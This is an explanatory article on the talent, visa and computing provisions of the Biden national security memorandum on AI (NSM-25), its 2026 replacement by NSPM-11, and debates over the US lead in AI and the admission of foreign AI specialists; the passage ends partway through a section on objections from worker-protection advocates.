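# Talent, Immigration and Computing Provisions of the Biden National Security Memorandum on AI

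## What the memorandum ordered, and how long it stayed in force

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was the first national security memorandum on AI. President Joe Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. Most of it concerns the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, and the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities. Section 3 covers the conditions under which American companies and universities develop AI. In that section, Biden directed agencies to bring foreign AI specialists into the country faster, to ease the building of data centres and the power supply they need, and to protect the supply chain for AI. The stated aim was to preserve the American lead over competitors. President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026,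 after it had been in force for 589 days, the first 88 of them under Biden.

### What a national security memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to executive branch departments and agencies. Presidents have used such directives since the Second World War, under names that vary by administration. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). The name makes no legal difference. *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on the law, concludes that a directive has the same force as an executive order. On the same view, a directive still binds agencies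 after the president who signed it leaves office, until a later president acts.

The memorandum binds officials only within powers that the president already holds. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a report written for Congress, explains that a directive has legal effect only if it rests on the Constitution or on authority that Congress has delegated. Biden could therefore tell officials how to use their existing discretion over visas, permits and budgets, but he could not rewrite the immigration statutes or spend money that Congress had not appropriated. Congress can also refuse to fund the work a directive calls for. Under Section 8 of NSM-25, every order in the memorandum is subject to existing law and available appropriations, and none gives a private party a right to enforce it in court. A visa applicant or data-centre developer who thought an agency was ignoring the memorandum could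 not sue under the memorandum alone.

Any pressure to carry out the memorandum had to come from inside the government. Biden required seven bodies, including the State, Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, to report to the president on their work within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. The Department of Homeland Security, which decides most petitions for work visas, was not one of them.

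There is precedent for using a national security directive to address domestic matters such as work visas and power lines. Galvin (2024), in *Overlooked Orders*, reviewed the public directives and found that presidents have increasingly used them to shape domestic and economic policy.

Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that Biden issued on 30 October 2023, led directly to NSM-25. In it, Biden asked for a proposed memorandum within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. Under section 4.8, the memorandum was to cover, in particular, how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, with safeguards, and how they should respond to adversaries' use of it. That section did not mention immigration or data centres. Visa measures for AI specialists were in section 5, along with a pilot scheme for sharing computing power with researchers. NSM-25 took up both and presented them as matters of national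 security.

### The orders, clause by clause

The table below lists the talent and computing clauses of section 3.1 and the supply-chain clause of section 3.2. Dates count from the day of signature.

| Clause | Order | Responsible office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1(b) | Policy statement: helping noncitizens highly skilled in AI to enter and work lawfully is a national security priority | Government as a whole | None |
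| 3.1(c)(i) | Use all available legal authorities to attract people with relevant technical expertise and bring them in rapidly, with appropriate vetting | State, Defense, Homeland Security | Ongoing |
| 3.1(c)(ii) | Prepare an analysis of the AI talent market in the United States and overseas | Chair of the Council of Economic Advisers | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| 3.1(c)(iii) | Coordinate an assessment of the private AI sector's competitive advantage, and recommend policies against the risks to it | Director of the National Economic Council | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
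| 3.1(c)(iv) | Convene agencies to explore faster visa processing for applicants who work with sensitive technologies | National security adviser | 90 days (22 January 2025) |
| 3.1(e)(i) | Consider large-scale AI when planning, building or renovating computing facilities; where appropriate, build facilities able to harness frontier AI | Defense, Energy, intelligence agencies | None |
| 3.1(e)(ii) | Share computing power and data with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers through the National AI Research Resource | National Science Foundation | Ongoing |
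| 3.1(e)(iii) | Launch a pilot project on federated AI and data sources | Energy | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| 3.1(e)(iv) | Coordinate efforts to streamline permits, approvals and incentives for AI infrastructure, power generation, transmission lines and fibre links | Office of the White House Chief of Staff, with Energy and others | None |
| 3.1(e)(v) | Use existing powers to invest in strategic AI technologies and encourage private investment; assess the need for new powers | State, Defense, Energy, Commerce, intelligence agencies | None |
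| 3.2(b)(ii) | Identify critical nodes in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them; then reduce those risks | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with other agencies | 180 days (22 April 2025), then ongoing |

Four of these orders are firm enough that an outsider with access to the files could check whether the responsible office had carried them out. The Council of Economic Advisers "shall prepare" its analysis, the National Economic Council must produce an assessment with recommendations, the Energy Department "shall launch" its pilot, and the intelligence director's office must draw up a list. The pilot is meant to test whether AI work at frontier scale (the scale of the most capable general-purpose models) performs well and efficiently when the computing or the data remain spread over separate sites.

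The visa clause concerns administrative processing, the further review that some applications undergo after the consular interview, while the applicant waits without a visa. One cause of such a review is a consular officer's request for a security advisory opinion, a check by several agencies in Washington, before deciding. An officer may request one when, for instance, the applicant works in a sensitive field. Biden told the national security adviser to convene the agencies involved to explore better resourcing for these reviews and "narrowing the criteria" that trigger the requests, as far as national security objectives allowed. The clause did not require them to adopt any option, so a single meeting that led to no rule change would have complied with its wording.

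Clause 3.1(c)(i) has the strongest language of the set and is also the hardest to enforce. The phrase "all available legal authorities" is broad, and an official who wanted to approve a borderline case could cite it. But Biden attached no number or date to it, and it covers only authorities the three departments already held.

The computing clauses are looser still. Agencies planning a new facility had to "consider" large-scale AI, and had to build for it only "where appropriate". The permitting clause gave the chief of staff's office a coordinating role but set no deliverable. The office was to work with state, local, Tribal and territorial governments as appropriate, and to keep the effort consistent with the administration's climate goals. Clean energy is the only kind of generation the clause mentions.

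NSM-25 created no new visa category, added no green cards, and did not change the yearly cap on the H-1B, the main temporary work visa for jobs that require a degree. It also set up no subsidy for data centres or chip factories; its investment clause refers only to powers that agencies already had. Most of these measures would have required Congress, which controls visa numbers and new spending. McKenzie (2024), in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security*, quoted the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, calling on Congress to "staple more green cards to STEM diplomas" in the speech that announced the memorandum.

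The memorandum's other weakness was its deadlines. McKenzie noted the day after the signing, before the election, that most of them would fall after Biden had left office. Every deadline in the talent and computing provisions did. The visa meeting was due on 22 January 2025, two days after the inauguration, and the four firm orders were due three months later. Only two deadlines in the public text fell within Biden's term, and both were for setting up groups of officials, one on procurement within 30 days and one on coordination within 45. Agencies could finish early, and the departing staff had good reason to, but any work they left undone passed to officials who had no commitment to the memorandum.

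### From the inauguration to rescission

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The same order revoked many other Biden directives, but not NSM-25. Trump instead told the new national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind within 45 days, by 6 March 2025.

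NSM-25 remained in force after the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which had called for it. The memorandum was a separate presidential act, and on the reasoning of the Office of Legal Counsel it stood until a president acted against it. But the revocation weakened the talent provisions. Biden had written clause 3.1(c)(i) as an addition to the visa tasks in section 5 of the order. Once those specific tasks were revoked, only the general instruction remained.

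Three days later, Trump ordered a further review in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed three senior advisers to examine every action taken under the revoked order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The first paragraph of NSM-25 says that the memorandum fulfills section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, so on a natural reading the review covered it.

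It was hard to say how the talent measures would fare under that test. Recruiting foreign AI scientists arguably serves American dominance in AI as directly as any other government measure. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) said it was unclear whether the order would undo Biden's policies on O-1 visas (for people of extraordinary ability), two classes of employment-based green card, and the temporary admission of foreign entrepreneurs.

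The most detailed forecast from those weeks is Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory assignments in NSM-25 and sorted the main ones by their chances:

- Provisions on bias and discrimination would probably go.
- The infrastructure provisions would probably survive or grow, because both parties wanted more data centres and more power. Shaw expected Trump to drop the preference for clean energy and to welcome fossil fuels and nuclear power. The clause on streamlining permits would last "unless the NSM is repealed in its entirety".
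- The measures against foreign threats, including the supply-chain clause, would probably continue, perhaps with China named openly.
- Efforts to hire and train AI specialists for the government would probably continue in some form.
- The provisions on skilled immigration were "uncertain".

Shaw's doubt about immigration came from a split among Trump's supporters. Trump had said "we need smart people coming into our country" and had appointed Sriram Krishnan, who wanted more H-1B visas, as an AI adviser. Elon Musk took the same side. A large part of Trump's political base opposed them, as did Stephen Miller and Tom Homan, who had pressed for cuts to the H-1B programme in the first term and were returning to senior posts on homeland security and the border.

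Shaw also described how a president can revoke a memorandum, in full or clause by clause, through a new memorandum or an executive order. A president can also informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out a provision without changing the text. So the fact that NSM-25 was still legally in force after January 2025 is not evidence that anyone was acting on it.

Trump revoked Biden's related order on AI infrastructure, Executive Order 14141, in July 2025, according to CounselStack's annotated federal code. NSM-25 remained in force for a little over ten months after that.

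### What replaced it

A single sentence in Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, justifies this by saying that NSM-25 was outdated, burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates", and fostered dependence on single vendors. These complaints concern how the government buys and uses AI, not visas, data centres or power lines. The talent and computing provisions therefore seem to have been rescinded because they were part of the document, not because anyone made a public case against them.

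Trump's NSPM-11 has no provision on visas or immigration, and its talent provisions cover only recruitment for the government. Agencies are to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit technical staff faster. The Office of Personnel Management had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a body of outside experts whom agencies could call on when needed. Biden had already told the security agencies to revise their hiring and retention policies in section 4.1 of NSM-25, and had ordered a committee of senior officials to work on the shortage in section 6. He had also sought specialists for the economy, an aim that Trump left out.

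The computing provisions narrowed in a similar way. NSPM-11 calls for a roadmap within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, to give the national security agencies adequate access to advanced computing. The roadmap should include new high-security facilities and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for AI. This order is more definite than Biden's instruction to "consider" large-scale AI when building, but it covers only the government's own machines. NSPM-11 has no counterpart to Biden's clauses on permits and power for private data centres, computing for university researchers, or public investment. It also does not repeat the order to map the critical nodes of the supply chain, although Trump wrote of a "secure and resilient supply chain" in the opening section and ordered new partnerships with companies to protect their AI technology.

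The lists of addressees show the same change of scope. Biden sent NSM-25 to 26 officials, including the secretary of commerce, the director of the National Science Foundation and the heads of both White House economic councils. Trump sent NSPM-11 to 15 officials, none from those four offices. The admission of foreign specialists lost its formal standing as a national security priority because NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25, omitted it. An omission does not prove that the administration had abandoned a subject, since it could pursue permits or chips through other orders.

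Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift in posture", from governance first to speed of adoption first. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Setting aside the rhetoric, Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, found "more continuity than change" in the policy that affects national security agencies. That judgement is fair for those agencies and for government hiring and computing, but not for the parts of section 3 about the wider economy.

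Shaw's forecast held up well on hiring, where NSPM-11 kept the aim under new names. Shaw's doubt about immigration was justified. The condition Shaw had attached to the infrastructure forecast was met when Trump repealed the whole memorandum, including the permitting clause. Funding depended on Congress under both documents. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, ended the other assessment for the Council by asking lawmakers to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into defence and intelligence legislation, with funding for talent and compute.

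## The case for preserving a national lead in AI, and its critics

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and the Technology and National Security Directorate, a team at the White House's National Security Council (NSC), made much of the public case for the talent and computing provisions. They argued that AI would change the balance of military power and that the government should help American companies stay ahead. Critics doubted that a national lead was safe to pursue or likely to last, and some thought it worth little to a country whose armed forces were slow to use AI.

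### The directorate and its part in the memorandum

The directorate was at work within weeks of Biden's inauguration. The incoming administration named Tarun Chhabra the directorate's senior director on 8 January 2021, in the Biden-Harris Transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021). In February, an NSC spokesperson listed the directorate among the teams whose work would cover China, according to Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021). Chhabra came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as did Ben Buchanan, who worked on technology at the NSC before becoming the White House special adviser on AI.

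Chhabra and Maher Bitar, the NSC's coordinator for intelligence and defence policy, discussed the draft memorandum at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in June 2024. In the transcript, CFR's *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*, both speak of it as their own work in progress. Bitar joked that so many agencies had joined the drafting that it was "the largest small group you can imagine". He also said that Chhabra could speak in more detail about talent, which suggests that the directorate handled those clauses. The memorandum assigned the clause on permits and power to the chief of staff's office, where Buchanan worked by then. He called it a "tasking that we gave to ourselves" in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, transcribed as *International AI Policy* (2024).

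### Why the administration wanted a lead

The argument starts from the forecast that frontier AI is "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition", as officials told reporters on a White House press call the day before the memorandum's release. Chhabra had put it more strongly at CFR. He thought that calling AI a force multiplier, as officials often do, undersold it, just as it would have undersold electricity in the late 19th century. He wanted above all to avoid the "strategic surprise" of discovering, on the battlefield or during an intelligence operation, that a rival had adopted a powerful technology first.

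In his speech of 24 October 2024, Sullivan said that progress in AI depends on people, advanced chips and electricity, and warned that the country would risk falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power. Buchanan had argued before entering government that computing power mattered more than data. In December 2024 he told CSIS that he was worried about electricity but not really about American access to money, chips or data.

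Private companies controlled most of these inputs, which Sullivan considered a break with the past. Public money had paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, so officials understood those technologies and could steer them. They were less able to understand or steer frontier AI. This helps explain why the provisions deal with visas, permits and power lines, which companies cannot supply for themselves.

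Sullivan also said that the lead was "not guaranteed". Federal funding for non-defence research had fallen that year, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 per cent a year. Lael Brainard, the director of the National Economic Council, wrote in a White House statement that American firms had developed critical technologies at home and that the industries had then moved offshore "for lack of critical public sector support". Buchanan gave chip manufacturing as an example.

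The comparison with chips is only partly apt, because AI companies were not short of capital. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan for CSIS, put the planned spending of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon on AI data centres and energy at $300 billion for 2025. Brainard's point holds better for where companies build, because even a company with plenty of money will build abroad if it cannot get a permit or a grid connection at home. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, wrote in its *Noteworthy* (2024) that energy delays had already spurred investment in data centres overseas, including in the Gulf.

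Two years before the memorandum, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, rejected the old "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. The new aim was "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase Buchanan later recalled from the speech.

### Promoting at home, denying abroad

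The strategy had a constructive half ("promote") and a restrictive half ("protect"). Sullivan's first two pillars in September 2022 were investing in science and technology and nurturing technical talent, as CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* recorded at the time. Chhabra repeated the emphasis on investment at Brookings (2022) two weeks later. The clauses on visas, computing and power in section 3.1 of the memorandum belong to the "promote" half. The supply-chain clause is a "protect" measure, though it is meant to keep American supplies safe, not to cut off anyone else's.

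On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced export controls that required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Buchanan traced the idea to a group that included himself, Chhabra and Chris McGuire. They had concluded that computing power was central to AI and that the United States and its partners controlled its supply. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, later adopted their own controls. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the US controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

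In 2022, the US officially justified its chip export controls by citing weapons of mass destruction and the Chinese military's use of the chips. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, some allies found this too narrow a reason for such a sharp change in trade policy. By that account, they got the fuller reason only two years later, when the memorandum showed that Washington thought frontier AI itself was strategically decisive.

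In his October 2024 speech, Sullivan previewed a further rule on how AI should spread around the world, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 as the AI diffusion rule. It extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to most of the world, with few limits for about 18 close allies, caps on how many chips most other countries could buy, and a near-total bar for China and other adversaries. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

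Neither measure survived intact. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the diffusion rule. The 2022 controls outlasted Biden, but Trump loosened them in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The goal of preserving a national lead changed less. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz lists technological dominance over China among the aims of Trump's AI agenda.

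Some critics shared the goal of preserving a national lead in AI. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS welcomed the domestic measures because restrictions on China "alone are insufficient", and noted that governments find restrictions easier.

### Does a race make AI less safe?

A more basic objection is that a race endangers everyone, including the winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

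Suppose the leading team is ahead in capability by a margin *d*, and both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. The risk is worth taking if *s* − *d* is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to the rival of letting the leader win, which is true whenever *s* is larger than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e* without giving the rival a reason to take that risk.

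This result supports the administration up to a point, since a longer lead leaves more room for caution. But enmity reduces safety, and denying chips to a rival may increase both the lead and enmity. For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a safety level of 0.5. If a government widens the lead to 0.3 and enmity doubles to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure enmity between two countries on this scale.

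Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that talk of a race does harm even before a race exists, because it feeds insecurity and makes cooperation on safety harder. Sullivan's speech is open to this criticism because he ended it by promising that "we will win the competition for the 21st century".

The administration's main reply was that safety does not slow progress. Sullivan said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that officials are slow to try a system they do not trust. He compared AI with the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster. An official on the press call made a similar point about the rules for agencies, which would experiment less if they did not know what the law allowed. CSIS added that civil servants worry about their careers, and that a clear list of forbidden uses reassures them that they are not unknowingly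 breaking a regulation.

This account is convincing for a government department buying software, but much less so for the companies that build frontier models. A developer deciding whether to spend another month on tests knows that a competitor may release first, a problem that a railway company with better brakes did not face. The government could not have delayed the release either, because testing by the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that NSM-25 made the main contact for AI developers, was entirely voluntary, as Buchanan stressed.

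Officials also said that they could talk to China while competing with it. American and Chinese experts met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The Washington Times (2024) reported Chhabra as saying that China had not accepted the American position that autonomous systems should be kept away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and that the United States would not negotiate over its technology controls. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls had not prevented this agreement, but neither country had to slow its AI development to make it, so it is weak evidence of whether they could agree on limits that required a sacrifice.

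### How long a lead can last

Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of CNAS, thought the memorandum was "perhaps being charitable" in describing the American head start. Developers had released many highly capable models openly, so Chinese companies were not far behind. Scharre assumed a gap of 18 to 24 months. Theft could close it faster, and Egan warned that a lead in computing would be "rendered moot" if an adversary stole the weights of a finished model, since it would not need to pay for training. Biden responded to the risk of theft by making threats to the AI sector a top intelligence priority.

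Export controls may also shorten a lead by giving China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Ellen Nakashima of *The Washington Post* raised this with Chhabra at CFR. He replied that China's drive for self-sufficiency had begun well before the controls, and that the only choice was whether to let China pursue it with full access to American technology in the meantime. He pointed to solar panels, telecoms equipment and minerals processing, which the United States had left to the market with poor results. Even if the drive began before the controls, they may still have sped it up.

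Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS saw a similar effect among friendly countries. Restrictions on who could import chips had led several of them to seek "sovereign AI" that did not depend on the United States. Controls also work only if they are enforced. Allen raised reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China, and of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making AI chips for Huawei. Buchanan accepted the need for enforcement, quoting a saying of his Commerce colleagues, "you don't dam half a river", but would not discuss particular cases.

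As of December 2026, American companies still had the strongest public models, with the best Chinese models some months behind. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba release some of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. The actual American lead may be wider, because the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

The United States has therefore kept a lead for two years, but a short one. If Scharre's range was right in 2024, the gap has shrunk despite the controls. The controls may still have helped, since the gap might have closed altogether without them. Scharre worried that Chinese developers would learn from openly released models, but by October 2025 an American company, Airbnb, was building on Chinese ones. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen models.

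### Whether having the best model matters

Other critics think the government should worry less about who builds the best model. Ding (2024), in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, studied past industrial revolutions and concluded that the countries that gained most had spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, regardless of who invented it. The United States overtook Britain this way in the late 19th century by training large numbers of engineers who could put new machinery to use. Ding's history suggests that the talent provisions were too narrow, because Biden sought "highly skilled" specialists for the frontier when a broad base of competent engineers matters more.

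Scharre argued that, for the military, "the U.S. lead doesn't amount to much" if American laboratories are 18 to 24 months ahead of China's but the Pentagon adopts AI 5 to 10 years later than the private sector. Sam Bresnick, in comments published by CSET, questioned the memorandum's emphasis on frontier models. He wrote in 2024 that their uses in military decision-making and logistics were still largely unproven, and that the memorandum left out the smaller models that run on drones and other hardware.

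Sullivan conceded most of this. He said a country with the best team could still lose if it never sent that team out to play, and much of the memorandum is about faster adoption by the security agencies. But he would not rely on adoption alone, because experts had given him conflicting forecasts. Some told him that AI would soon level off, in which case applying existing systems would matter most. Others expected capabilities to keep growing quickly within the decade, and he had to prepare for both. AI has not levelled off since, which strengthens his case for staying close to the frontier. It does not answer Scharre's arithmetic, because an agency that adopts AI five years late misses more when the technology moves faster.

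### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement over durability is the easiest to test. Analysts can estimate how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones and compare that gap with China's access to chips. Trump's decision on the H200 offers a rough experiment. If large sales go ahead and the gap closes faster, the directorate was right about the importance of computing power. If the sales make no difference to the gap, methods, talent or smuggling probably matter more. China's own chip production is changing at the same time, which would complicate the comparison.

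The value of a lead depends on how quickly each country's military starts using new models, and most of that information is secret. A useful public measure would be the time between a model's release and its approval for use on classified American systems. If this delay is longer than the lead, a rival with faster procurement could field an equivalent model first.

The best evidence on racing would come from the developers. If companies test for longer when they are well ahead and cut testing when a competitor gets close, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman have described the problem correctly, and a lead improves safety only while it is large. If testing times do not respond to competition, the objection is much weaker. To find out, the government would need dated records of when each company finished training a model, how long it tested the model, and what it knew about its rivals at the time.

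## Foreign specialists: visa processing and the dispute over admission

The government has more direct control over the supply of people than over the other inputs to AI progress that Sullivan had named, because foreign researchers need its permission to work in the United States. Some critics feared that granting this permission faster would undercut American workers, and others feared that it would help rivals acquire American technology.

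### One application, step by step

For example, an American AI company that offers a job to a Chinese machine-learning researcher first enters the researcher in the H-1B lottery. If the researcher is selected and immigration officials approve the company's petition, the researcher applies for the visa at a US consulate.

*Border Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the next steps in detail. A consular officer reviews the application, checks the name against a lookout database, takes fingerprints and a photograph, and interviews the applicant. At the time of the audit, applicants whose cases raised no concerns usually received their visas within 24 hours.

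An AI researcher's visa application may well raise concerns under the Technology Alert List, a State Department list of sensitive fields based on export-control law. If the consular officer judges that the applicant's background or planned work could involve anything on the list, the officer can request a type of security advisory opinion called Visas Mantis. The officer refuses the visa for the time being under section 221(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, and administrative processing begins.

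The State Department's *9 FAM 40.31 Notes* (2012), part of its manual for consular staff, encouraged officers to make Mantis requests. A request was mandatory only if an applicant planned to work in a critical field and held a passport from, or worked for, a country on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. China was not on that list. For everyone else, officers could skip the request only if they believed that the legal bar on people coming to export technology illegally clearly did not apply. Officers were not expected to understand every field, but they were to listen for key words and send the case to Washington "when in doubt".

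The officer's request describes the applicant's exact specialty, employer, funding and plans for using the knowledge. In 2005 the State Department's nonproliferation bureau and other agencies had ten working days to reply. The Commerce and Energy departments received the cases but did not routinely answer, and the FBI had agreed to stop clearing each case. Washington University in St. Louis, which advises its foreign staff on visas, lists the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the CIA among the agencies that may take part today. The State Department's consular bureau combines the replies into one opinion, which states an objection, states no objection, or asks for more information. The officer cannot issue a visa before the opinion arrives, but makes the final decision.

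GAO (2004) found that Mantis cases from the spring of 2003 took an average of 67 days to process. By November 2004 the average was about 15 days. Consular officers submitted roughly 20,000 Mantis cases that year, and fewer than 2 per cent ended in refusal.

More recent evidence is patchy. The State Department's *Facilitating Travel and Safeguarding National Security* (2023) reported that since October 2022 officials had immediately resolved most cases that would once have needed extra processing, with help from a shared National Vetting Center. *State Department Administrative Processing Visa Delays Continue Despite Reforms* (2023), an article by the law firm Mobilework.law, reported that many cases still took a very long time, particularly for Russian, Chinese and Iranian applicants. Both accounts can be true, since the reform may have sped up easy cases but not hard ones. The Harvard International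 Office's *Administrative Processing FAQ* says the department aims to finish within 60 days but warns that some cases take months.

Outsiders cannot check what currently triggers a Mantis review. The government has withheld the alert list and nearly all of the current manual section on Mantis, according to Visaserve's *VISAS MANTIS and Implications for Trump's "Extreme Vetting"*, a law firm's guide.

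### What narrower triggers would change

Narrower criteria, one of the two remedies in Biden's visa clause, would help people whom the government eventually admits. On the 2004 figures, the government refused fewer than 400 of the 20,000 applicants in a year. If officials had removed some low-risk AI work from the list, or told officers to refer fewer doubtful cases, many of the others would have avoided the wait.

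Adding resources might have achieved as much as shortening the list of sensitive fields. The drop in processing time from 67 days to 15 did not depend on a shorter list. GAO credited extra staff, better guidance for officers, an electronic tracking system, clearer agency roles and clearances that stayed valid for longer. A government worried about espionage could repeat most of those steps without exempting anyone from review.

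Neither remedy would help a researcher who never reaches the interview. The government can award 85,000 new H-1B visas a year under the cap, and employers file hundreds of thousands of registrations for them. The cap generally applies to AI companies, though universities and some other employers are exempt.

A researcher who passes the security check in two weeks could still wait years for permanent residence (a green card), which has a separate queue. Neufeld (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the backlogs in high-skilled immigration at more than one million. Per-country limits on green cards make the wait longest for people from India and China, where about a third of elite AI researchers come from.

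### The AI Talent Report

The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, which the White House published on 14 January 2025, is the best official evidence on how much these barriers matter. It fits the description of the AI talent market analysis that Biden ordered in the memorandum, and it appeared more than three months before that analysis was due.

The Council counted degrees because job titles miss people who could do AI work but have other jobs. It reviewed the 2,320 fields in the federal database of university degrees and classed 154 as directly or indirectly relevant to AI software or hardware. Counting only degrees labelled "artificial intelligence" would have missed most of the supply, since American universities awarded just 205 such doctorates in 2022, compared with 1,484 in computer science. But the broader definition also included fields such as welding engineering technology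 and audio engineering technology, so the totals cover a technical workforce much larger than the one that builds frontier AI.

Noncitizens received 59 per cent of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022, compared with around 20 per cent in other subjects. The report's summary gives the share as "nearly half", which does not match its data. That may be the figure for science and engineering as a whole, which is around half. Noncitizens received only 11 per cent of AI-relevant bachelor's degrees, so the country depends most on foreigners at the doctoral level, where research careers begin.

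To measure quality, the Council looked at where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, worked. In 2019, 59 per cent of them worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China. By 2022 the shares were 42 and 28 per cent. The Council attributed part of the change to new top-tier laboratories in China. Because the field was growing, the number of researchers in the United States may not have fallen even though their share did. Acceptance at one conference is also an imperfect test of talent.

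The Council combined its count of doctorates with career data from MacroPolo, a research team at the Paulson Institute. It estimated that about as many people left the United States after an AI-relevant doctorate as arrived with one from abroad, so the country was not suffering a net loss of talent at that stage. This balance does not show that visa policy did no harm, because easier admission could have reduced departures and increased arrivals. Over half of the noncitizens with AI doctorates who left said immigration problems were relevant to their decision. Of those who stayed in the United States, 60 per cent reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12 per cent of those who went to other countries.

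These estimates have a weakness because the Council applied the movements of an elite group at one conference to everyone with an AI-relevant doctorate, including people in fields whose researchers seldom submit papers to that conference.

Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, reported that about 72 per cent of elite AI researchers had earned their first degree outside the United States. Sixty per cent of the American companies on that year's Forbes list of 50 promising AI start-ups had at least one immigrant co-founder.

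### Admission as a security asset

The argument for admitting foreign specialists is that it gives a country scarce AI talent and denies that talent to rivals. Kraus pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model with relatively modest computing power, apparently because its engineers were exceptionally good. If talent can partly make up for a shortage of chips, a government that restricts chip exports to China has an added reason to recruit the people who could work around the restrictions. In testimony to Congress, Neufeld (2026) argued that immigration policy lets the United States determine whether it or its adversaries will be home to the next breakthroughs.

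Kraus also noted that "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, had eight authors, six of them born abroad. In a 2021 survey, 69 per cent of US-based AI researchers called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good research.

The numbers show that the American industry relies on immigrants, but they don't measure how much it would lose if the government admitted fewer. Some of the researchers who weren't admitted would work remotely or for an American company's foreign office, and some Americans would take the vacant jobs. Companies could probably replace ordinary engineers, who account for most H-1B workers, more easily than the few hundred people they compete for with nine-figure pay packages.

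### The protection of American workers

The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, objected to the memorandum within a week. Jacobs (2024), in *President Biden Directs Agencies to Fast Track Immigrant Visas*, read the visa clause as an order to speed up green cards for foreign workers in science and technology. Jacobs expected the administration to exempt these workers' employers from labour certification, which requires an employer to show that no qualified American is available and that hiring a foreigner will not depress wages. The Labor Department can grant this exemption by adding an occupation to Schedule A, its list of jobs with a recognised shortage.

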